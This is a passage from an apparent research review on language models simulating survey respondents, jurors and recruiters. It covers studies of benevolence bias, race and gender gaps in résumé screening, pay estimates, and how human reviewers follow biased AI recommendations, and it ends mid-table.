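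Wang mainly investigated where the models' knowledge of each country came from. Given only a person's gender, age and year of birth, Qwen produced country averages that were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across the 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone, with no facts about the person, also gave 0.52, while a full profile drawn from 20 survey variables gave 0.44, so Qwen's answers were based mostly on an assumption about the country.

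That assumption was almost no help in predicting individuals' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between people's real answers and the simulated ones was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model using five demographic traits. Even for country averages, Qwen's error was more than three times as large as the error from averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries.

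These were small models, already old in 2026, but newer ones also have trouble producing realistic individuals. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a silicon sample could contain the right share of churchgoers and the right share of socialists, yet combine these and other answers in ways that no real person does. (The churchgoers and socialists are an illustration.) To detect this, they treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one. They then compare the distances with those between real people:

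coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure focuses on the people the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulated people match as well as another sample of real people would.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 nano, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a US values survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the 2024 election survey, where lower scores are better. A program that picked each answer at random, in the proportions that real people gave, did better, with 1.16 and 1.25. One that also took account of correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison slightly favours the programs because the researchers fitted both to the answers of the people they were trying to match. Still, the random program is a weak baseline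 because it ignores any connection between answers. Some larger models and more generous settings came close to the random program or beat it, but none matched the program that used the correlations.

### Gender labels in the European Parliament

Demographic labels may matter less when a model also has good evidence about the individual. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models speeches from European Parliament debates and asked them to predict how each speaker had voted. Half of the 1,548 test speeches were by members who voted for the proposal and half by members who voted against it. The researchers ran the test without gender labels, with the true labels, with the labels swapped, with every speaker labelled male, and with every speaker labelled female.

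| Model | No label | True label | Swapped | All male | All female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.1% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Mistral Large | 75.4% | 77.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.6% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

All five models were least accurate when every speaker was labelled female. In Llama, Mistral and Claude, accuracy fell mainly on votes against a proposal. The label "female" may have led these models to predict more support, in which case a stereotype made the simulation less accurate.

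However, Claude's figures are not quite consistent. Together, the true and swapped runs present every speech once with a male label and once with a female one, as do the all-male and all-female runs. Apart from chance, the two pairs should therefore have the same average accuracy. GPT-4o's averages nearly match, at 83.8% and 83.7%, but Claude's are 82.1% and 79.9%. This unexplained difference is more than half as large as Claude's drop from the true labels to the all-female ones. Something besides gender may have differed between the runs.

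GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed with the label, although the same model greatly exaggerated the difference between male and female voters in Yu and colleagues' simulation. The label probably mattered little because the model could rely on the speeches instead of guessing from gender. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

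### Simulated jurors

Lawyers sometimes rehearse a case in front of people who resemble the likely jury, and some have started to use language models for this. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models as jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases. Each case had two versions with the same evidence, one with a defendant who fitted a common stereotype and one with a defendant who went against it. The models judged each defendant as 12 juror personas, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with and without a statement from the defendant in court. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

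Wu scored each juror's ideology and each defendant's appeal to conservatives or liberals from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), then multiplied the two:

background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's appeal

A juror at +3 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at +4 and −12 with a defendant at −4. In nearly all the models, jurors gave the stereotypical defendant a milder verdict than the other version when the fit was positive and a harsher one when it was negative. Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones overall.

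Wu had no matched human data on whether jurors are harsher on defendants with the opposite background. Twelve people without legal training judged 25 of the cases, but nearly all were politically moderate, so Wu left the match between juror and defendant backgrounds out of the human analysis. The human data cover only the effect of the defendant's statement, after which people kept their original verdict 70% of the time, within the models' range of 62% to 89%.

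Wu cites earlier studies of real and mock jurors which found that people can be more lenient towards defendants like themselves. The direction of the models' bias is therefore plausible, but this experiment can't show whether its size is realistic. Wu suggests that the human participants easily overlooked the defendant's background when reading a text. If so, the models reacted to it more strongly than people given the same material.

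Two features of the design probably increased the effect. The models' instructions stated that a juror's background might affect the decision. GPT-5.4, one of the 20 models tested as jurors, also generated the cases, the jurors and the scores for each defendant's appeal, although human experts checked the cases and scores. The result may partly reflect agreement among language models about who would sympathise with whom.

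The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of race or gender. In the examples that Wu gave GPT-5.4, the two versions of a defendant have the same age, race and sex but differ in wealth, education or personality. One pair is a poor Black woman aged 37 and a rich, educated Black woman of the same age. A difference between the verdicts on these two women would not be racial bias in the sense used in correspondence audits.

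### Softened answers

Some simulations make people too kind, rather than exaggerating the differences between groups. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "benevolence bias" to mean a model's tendency to choose kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than people do.

They took 406 questions from four sources: the American National Election Studies, the General Social Survey (also American), the World Values Survey, and an international study of how people weigh gains against losses. They sorted the questions into six categories:

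- social desirability, or presenting oneself in an approved way;
- harm aversion;
- prosociality, or willingness to help others;
- benevolent interpretation of other people's behaviour;
- optimism about fairness;
- emotional softening.

The models answered in the role of real respondents, based on demographic profiles. Li and colleagues ranked each question's answer options from least to most benevolent and calculated two measures.

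The Benevolence Tendency Bias (BTB) compares the overall distributions of answers:

BTB = Σ (i/N) × (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

Here N is the number of options, Fᵢ is the share of simulated answers on option i, and Gᵢ is the share of human answers on it. Zero means no shift on average, and a positive number means the model is more benevolent. On a question with four options, moving everyone one step towards the benevolent end adds 0.25.

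The Benevolence Win Rate (BWR) compares each simulated answer with a human one. The model scores 1 if its answer is more benevolent, 0.5 if the two are equally benevolent and 0 if it is less benevolent. The average is 0.5 if neither side tends to be more benevolent.

The models were a little too kind, mainly on questions about harm aversion (BTB 0.066, BWR 0.569) and social desirability (0.059 and 0.565). With four options, a BTB of 0.059 is equivalent to about 24% of respondents choosing an answer one step kinder. The shift was positive in all 18 models for social desirability and in all but xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast for harm aversion. The study's results table lists 23 models rather than 18, and the same pattern holds across them. Emotional softening showed almost no shift (0.001), and the other three categories showed small ones.

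Li and colleagues trace the bias to alignment training by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. Instruction tuning increased the bias at four of five model sizes, most of all at the largest. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, where it fell slightly. This is good evidence about Qwen 2.5, but it is only one family, and it does not show which part of the training is responsible. (Whether alignment training also causes hiring gaps is a separate question.)

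The size of the bias also depended on how the researchers framed the question. It was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a persona, and smallest when it predicted which option the person would choose. Li and colleagues suggest that prediction encourages a more detached view. The model's answers were still kinder than the human average in all three versions.

Li and colleagues gave three models "malicious" personas, profiles rewritten so that each person was antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. The answers became less kind on optimism about fairness, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation, but they never fell below the human average on social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion. A simulated population that cannot include people nastier than average will be misleading about the attitudes that many researchers want to study.

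The result is less clear for prosociality than for the other two traits. One of the three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a win rate of 0.48 on prosociality with ordinary personas, slightly below the human average. If its malicious personas stayed above that average, they must have been more helpful than the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues do report that the rewriting sometimes raised scores slightly.

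Flattening could also produce part of the benevolence bias. Suppose 70% of people choose the kindest option and 30% choose the next one down. A model that always gives the most common answer will choose the kindest option for everyone, so its BTB will be positive even if it has no separate tendency to favour kind answers. Flattening would not explain the results for the malicious personas, though, because describing a person as selfish should change which answer is most likely.

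### Contrastive calibration

Li and colleagues also propose a correction that does not require retraining the model. They ask each question twice, once with the persona and once with a neutral prompt that says only that the model is a survey respondent. The neutral answer shows which option the model favours by default. They then reduce the probability of that option:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona, question) ÷ P(a | neutral, question)^α

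P*(a) is the corrected probability of answer a, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Suppose a question has a kind answer and an unkind one. The model gives the kind answer a probability of 90% with the neutral prompt and 80% with Ben's persona. The calculation uses α = 0.5 and has three steps.

1. Kind answer: 0.80 ÷ √0.90 = 0.843.
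2. Unkind answer: 0.20 ÷ √0.10 = 0.632.
3. Rescale: 0.843 ÷ (0.843 + 0.632) = 57% for the kind answer, leaving 43% for the unkind one.

The table adds a second persona, Ann, who starts at 90%.

| Strength of correction | Ann, kind answer | Ben, kind answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| α = 0.5 | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| α = 1 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |

In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, setting α to 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average, while setting it to 1 pushed several below that average. Asking the models to reconsider their answers also helped, but less.

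The method treats the model's default preference as bias, although some of it may reflect real agreement among people. If 99% of people think theft is wrong and the model gives that answer 99% of the time with either prompt, a correction of 0.5 lowers the model's figure to 91%. Researchers need some human answers to tell whether a value of α improves the simulation.

The example also shows that a correction for softening can widen the gap between groups. With two options, the formula leaves the ratio between Ann's and Ben's odds unchanged, but it moves both of them away from the top of the scale, where the same ratio produces a smaller gap in percentage points. The wider gap is an improvement if the model had understated the real difference, but makes the error worse if the model had exaggerated it. A researcher should therefore check group differences as well as averages.

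### Do models also soften prejudice?

Li and colleagues' questions measure general values, such as helping others and avoiding harm, rather than racial or gender prejudice, so a model might overstate how helpful people are while reproducing their prejudices accurately.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, come closer to measuring prejudice. They used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 World Values Survey participants from Singapore, giving each persona 14 demographic traits. They asked the questions both in small batches and all at once.

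| Average answer | Real people | GPT-5.4, small groups | GPT-5.4, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immigration (0 to 2, higher is more favourable)** | | | |
| Fills important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Strengthens cultural diversity | 1.20 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Gives asylum to the persecuted | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| Increases crime (reversed) | 1.04 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Increases unemployment (reversed) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
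| Leads to social conflict (reversed) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Justifiable? (1 = never, 10 = always)** | | | |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| A man beating his wife | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simulated Singaporeans agreed almost unanimously that immigration has benefits, which made them much more positive than real Singaporeans. Their views on its harms were mostly close to those of real people, but when GPT-5.4 answered all the questions at once, they worried more about unemployment than real people did. The model therefore did not simply remove hostility to immigrants.

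The simulated people were also more accepting of homosexuality. Flattening is unlikely to explain this, because the human average is near the disapproving end of the scale and a model that repeated the most common answer would probably have moved further towards that end. Flattening could explain the answers on wife-beating. Most real people say it is never justifiable, and the minority who disagree almost disappeared in the simulation. Lam and colleagues found the same pattern for theft, bribery and political violence.

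Some apparent changes in prejudice come from the format of the question. In Wang's European tests, Qwen ranked countries almost backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (a correlation of −0.82), so tolerant countries appeared intolerant. Low numbers meant agreement on this question, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described both ends of the scale in words, such reversals largely disappeared.

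*Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a language model on a survey item about racial resentment, a standard measure of prejudice that concerns the belief that Black Americans demand too much or try too little. The model predicted "agree" too often and identified only 56% of the people who disagreed. These errors could have made people seem either more or less prejudiced, because racial resentment surveys include some statements that resentful people support and others that they reject.

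Softening may also be stronger for some groups than for others. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) found that a model gave extremely "harmless" answers to politically sensitive questions, more so for simulated Black respondents than for White ones, and more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Even if Black and White respondents gave the same range of answers in the real survey, uneven softening would make their simulated counterparts' answers differ.

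## Résumé experiments with models as recruiters

A model that screens job applications is in the decider role, and researchers test it much as they test employers, with correspondence audits. The results depend heavily on what researchers ask the model to decide. Recent models often favour women and Black applicants when choosing whom to interview, but some models suggest higher salaries for men.

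### Callbacks from fourteen models

Gao and colleagues based their experiment on Kline and colleagues' audit of large US employers. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

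The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether that person should get a phone interview. They set the models to always give their most likely answer and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden step-by-step reasoning. A second test, on gender, used thirteen of the models and 48,048 pairs, each with one man and one woman.

The table lists the models in the study's order, roughly oldest to newest. A positive race gap favours White names, and a positive gender gap favours men. The callback rates come from the race test.

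| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Only the White-named applicant called back | Only the Black-named applicant called back | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
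| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
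| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

Of the fourteen models tested for racial bias, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini and Grok also leaned towards Black names, but with so many models tested, chance could explain gaps that small. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant race gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that clearly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini treated men and women alike.

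GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost the same as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. But because the model called back 91% of applicants, its log discrimination ratio is only about −0.02, compared with −0.09 for those employers. The relative gap looks larger in rejections, since the model turned down about 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names most, has a log ratio of about +0.07, almost as far from equal treatment as the employers' ratio but in the opposite direction.

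### Why only some pairs count

When a model accepts both applicants in a pair, or rejects both, the pair gives no information about which name it favours. GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. In 953 of these it called back only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. These counts produce the whole gap:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

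If neither kind of name had an advantage, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour the White name, typically give or take about 19. The actual count is 255 higher than 698, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Gao and colleagues tested this formally with McNemar's test.

The same counts show that a model without a race gap can still treat applicants differently when only their names differ. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, split its 2,803 differing pairs almost evenly, so its gap was close to zero. But it called back only 13% of applicants, and by our calculation from these figures, about 45% of those callbacks went to someone whose twin it rejected. Some of this may be random variation, since a model's answers can vary a little even at the most predictable setting. Running the same prompts twice would show how much.

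### A reversal that rests on one model

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across generations of models. The later generation includes thirteen models from eight developers, none of which significantly favoured White names or men. But the earlier generation consists only of GPT-3.5-turbo, and one model can't show that models from 2023 generally favoured White applicants. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 test of a few models that found no detectable bias by race or gender, although its résumés also differed in quality, which would make a small gap hard to see.

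Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring White names tend to favour men, and suggest that a common cause in alignment training shifts both preferences. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07, so there is no sign of a link among the later models. Of these, Llama 3.1 8B had by far the largest race gap but only a modest gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku had a very large gender gap and no significant race gap.

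Another experiment suggests that the preference for women predates 2024. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or early 2024. Across all the models, a woman was about 14% more likely to be hired than a man with the same résumé. With a plain prompt and ordinary male and female names, however, the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six models tested that way. The overall result still does not fit a simple shift from early models favouring men to later ones favouring women.

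### Choosing between two candidates

Recruiters often compare applicants with each other, but Gao and colleagues' models never did. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose the better of two candidates for a job. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model judged the pair again with the names swapped so that neither sex had the better CVs overall.

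The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women, and their combined results showed the same preference in each of the 70 professions, although it was not statistically significant for carpenters.

When the names on two CVs are swapped, a model that ignores names picks the same CV both times, and so picks the woman once and the man once. Women were picked 56.9% of the time, so the models must have picked the woman both times in about 14 more pairs out of every 100 than they picked the man both times.

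The models favoured women overall, but they also reproduced a stereotype. They chose female-named candidates more often in professions where more of the actual workers are women, with a correlation of 0.48.

Rozado ran several variations to find out what the models were responding to:

- Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%.
- Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and giving each label equally often to the men's and women's CVs, removed the gender difference.
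- Adding pronouns to one candidate's name made the models choose that person 53.0% of the time, and this helped both men and women.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had this preference. An employer who always listed men first could therefore hide the models' preference for women or even reverse it.

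The gender difference almost disappeared when the models rated each CV alone, from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. When two CVs are about equally good, a slight preference can decide the choice without being large enough to change a rating. But judging applicants one at a time does not guarantee equal treatment. Gao and colleagues also showed models one applicant at a time, and Claude 3 Haiku's callback rate was still 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men.

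Language models wrote all of Rozado's CVs and job descriptions, and the two CVs in a pair were usually close in quality. The experiment therefore shows how models choose between nearly tied candidates, as recruiters often must in the last round of hiring, but not whether a model would choose a clearly weaker woman over a stronger man.

### Selection and pay

Gerszberg and colleagues gave models 120 real résumés from 24 fields and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. They asked about pay as well as hiring because an employer who interviews more women may still pay them less. Most models favoured women on qualifications and hiring but men on pay. GPT-4 and Gemini did not favour men on pay.

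The pay differences were mostly small. In the most extreme case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, when prompted to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Averaged across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents. Gerszberg and colleagues compare this with full-time workers in the United States, among whom women earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned.

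Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in a much larger experiment. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior human-resources expert with fairness training. Average estimates were higher for men in all ten pairings of model and persona, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, or about $760 to $2,700 a year. Differences by race were much less consistent.

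But the résumés differed in more than gender. In one example, the woman is Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man is Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A reader might expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, regardless of gender. The researchers also added phrases to men's résumés that suggest seniority more directly, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair".

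Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also made crossed versions, with a man's name and the women's wording or a woman's name and the men's wording. This let them measure the effect of the name, title and pronouns separately from the effect of the wording. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so the experiment covered four models.

| Model | Regular recruiter: man's name, title and pronouns | Regular recruiter: men's wording | Senior expert: man's name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: men's wording |
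|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (not significant) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (not significant) | +2.85% |

The men's wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. The effect of gender alone is therefore smaller and less general than the main result suggests.

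The contrast between selection and pay is more convincing for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini called back women 1.85 points more often than men. The same model seems to favour men on pay in Keita and colleagues' main experiment, but the crossed versions show no detectable advantage for a man's name, so the apparent contrast may come entirely from the added wording. The DeepSeek version that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for callbacks by 2.12 points. The version in the pay experiment, acting as a regular recruiter, estimated 1.47% more pay for a man even with the same wording.

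One possible reason for the contrast is that a salary question is partly factual. Women earn less than men on average, so a model trying to estimate a realistic salary may copy the existing pay gap. It would then be acting as a simulator, even though the employer wants a fair decision. Neither team tested this explanation. Keita and colleagues found that the gap grew in eight of the ten panels when they told the models to base the estimate only on the name, which would make sense if the models treat gender as information about pay. But that instruction may also have encouraged the models to give the name more weight.

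The models' other outputs showed smaller differences. When Keita and colleagues asked for suitable jobs, the models listed a managerial title first 0.5 to 2 percentage points more often for men than for women. In short written recommendations, the models described women as warmer and men as more assertive, but mostly because they repeated words that the researchers had put in the résumés.

### The wording of the job advertisement

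The wording of a job advertisement can change a model's preferences among the same candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small open models with 20 pairs of advertisements in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Both versions in a pair had the same job title. The inclusive version promised, for example, "structured, bias-aware evaluation" and welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which the researchers treat as coded ways of excluding people.

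The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompts included the candidate's race but nothing about their education or experience.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

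With inclusive wording, the models scored non-White candidates 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than White ones, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". With exclusionary wording, non-White candidates' scores fell the most, which the researchers describe as a penalty. But White candidates still had the lowest average, so in the pooled results this wording mostly removed an advantage. Mistral, however, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the wording was exclusionary.

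The experiment had no neutral advertisement for comparison, so it can't show whether the inclusive wording raised scores, the exclusionary wording lowered them, or both. The task also differs from screening applicants. If an employer welcomes under-represented candidates, a recruitment agent might reasonably recommend it more strongly to a Black candidate than to a White one, but the same preference would be harder to defend when deciding who deserves an interview. Race was also the only fact given about the candidate, so the effect would probably be smaller with a full résumé.

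A similar test compared advertisements that stressed competition and dominance with ones that stressed cooperation and support. Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men's average rose from 6.85 to 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. Women scored slightly lower than men for competitive jobs and higher for cooperative ones. The job titles also differed between the two styles, but the wording of the descriptions caused the effect on women, which remained when the researchers removed the titles and disappeared when they showed only the titles.

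These results suggest that an audit with one style of job advertisement may not predict how the same model behaves with another. Gao and colleagues avoided invented advertisements by using real postings, but they gave the models only the firm, title, location and date, not the job description.

### Human reviewers and biased recommendations

All these experiments stop before anyone is hired. In many companies, a model's output is a recommendation to a person, who may correct its bias, ignore it or pass it on. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and they test how well this review protects against a model's bias.

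The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each trial, a participant read five résumés and picked three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The résumés signalled race through names and roles in organisations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union.

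Each participant completed one trial without advice and three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations in advance:

- Neutral recommendations included one White and one non-White candidate.
- Moderately biased ones favoured one group at a rate based on earlier tests of real models, or favoured the other group at the same rate. In the comparison of White and Black candidates for high-status jobs, for instance, 83.5% of the recommendations favoured White men in one version and 16.5% in the other.
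- Severely biased ones always favoured the same group.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, their choices moved towards the group it favoured. Participants followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work. Some participants followed biased advice even when they considered it poor or unimportant.

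People can therefore adopt a model's bias whichever group it favours. If recruiters behave like these participants, a model that favours Black applicants or women will change the shortlist just as one that favours White men would, and human review would not restore equal treatment.

The experiment made it easy to follow the advice, though, because the four real candidates were equally good and a participant lost nothing by accepting the recommendation. Participants also couldn't see the moderate bias, since each saw only one such trial and the bias appeared only across many. A recruiter who uses one system for months has more chance to notice a pattern, but would struggle to detect a gap as small as the two or three points that Gao and colleagues measured, which is much smaller than the moderate bias in this experiment.

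The participants also showed no racial preference of their own, unlike the employers in correspondence audits. They may have guessed the study was about race, or differed from professional recruiters. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a recruiter who favours White applicants uses a model that favours Black ones. The recommendations were also not the only influence on participants' choices. Completing a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job.

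### Hiring tools in use

The best data on real automated screening come from tools that are not language models. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations by pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Their data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played short computer games for these tools instead of submitting a résumé. The games measured traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The program then recommended applicants whose results looked more like the employees'. It received no names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program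 before using it.

The study compares the rates at which the tools recommended real applicants from different groups, who may also have differed in other ways. This is different from what a correspondence audit measures, because these programs had no demographic cue to react to. US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such comparisons. A process may have an "adverse impact" on a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to be chance.

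With all jobs combined, the tools' recommendations satisfied the four-fifths rule. The tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, respectively.

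Averaging results across many jobs can hide such differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance. The average would look fair even though the tool treated the groups differently for both kinds of job. Averages in tests of language models could have the same problem, because they usually combine many occupations. (The Stanford HAI summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the full study they are shares of applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the affected positions.)

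Adverse impact does not prove unfair treatment. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't tell whether the games measured relevant abilities or merely favoured people who resembled current staff. Most applicants also did not report their race, so the true size of the differences is uncertain.

The study also shows that when many employers rely on one supplier, more applicants can be rejected everywhere they apply. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. In Kline and colleagues' audit, by contrast, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. A language model shared by many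 employers could likewise repeat one unfair judgement across a whole job market.

It is still unclear how well the résumé experiments predict the effects of real hiring tools. Stanford HAI notes that companies are now building hiring tools with language models, but the pymetrics data end in 2022 and include none of these tools. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell from the data who got the jobs, because they did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations in their final decisions.

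## Models before and after alignment training

The résumé experiments mostly tested finished assistants, so they can't show whether a preference for women or Black applicants comes from the text a model first learned to predict or from later alignment training. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour White names from ordinary text, and that successive generations of alignment training first reversed this preference and then moved towards neutrality. But they tested no base models, so this remained a hypothesis.

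### Ten pairs of models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 aligned models and nine base models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they invented 100 candidates using public data on typical education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these traits in a block near the top. Each model then made 400 choices between two candidates for each occupation, or 70,800 in total.

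The candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as demographics. To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing A over B = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

The sum covers gender, race, disability, five kinds of qualification and the order of the résumés. A trait with a weight of zero makes no difference to the choice. Since the model must choose exactly one candidate, the odds equal the ratio of the two candidates' chances of being chosen, so the weight on a demographic trait is a log discrimination ratio.

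Comparing all 20 aligned models with all nine base models would not isolate the effect of alignment training, because the aligned group includes models such as GPT-5 that have no public base version. The researchers therefore also compared ten matched pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and first stage of training, and they saw the same kinds of résumés, so a systematic difference between them should come from the later training.

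Two of the matches are slightly inexact, because Llama 3.3 70B is compared with the base version of Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models share one base. More importantly, the comparison measures alignment training as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of training on how to treat women or disabled people from those of the more basic training to follow prompts.

### Comparison with human employers

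The table compares the 20 aligned models with the human baselines from the meta-analysis of correspondence audits.

| Comparison | Employers (log ratio) | Aligned models (log ratio) | How often models chose the first group | Result |
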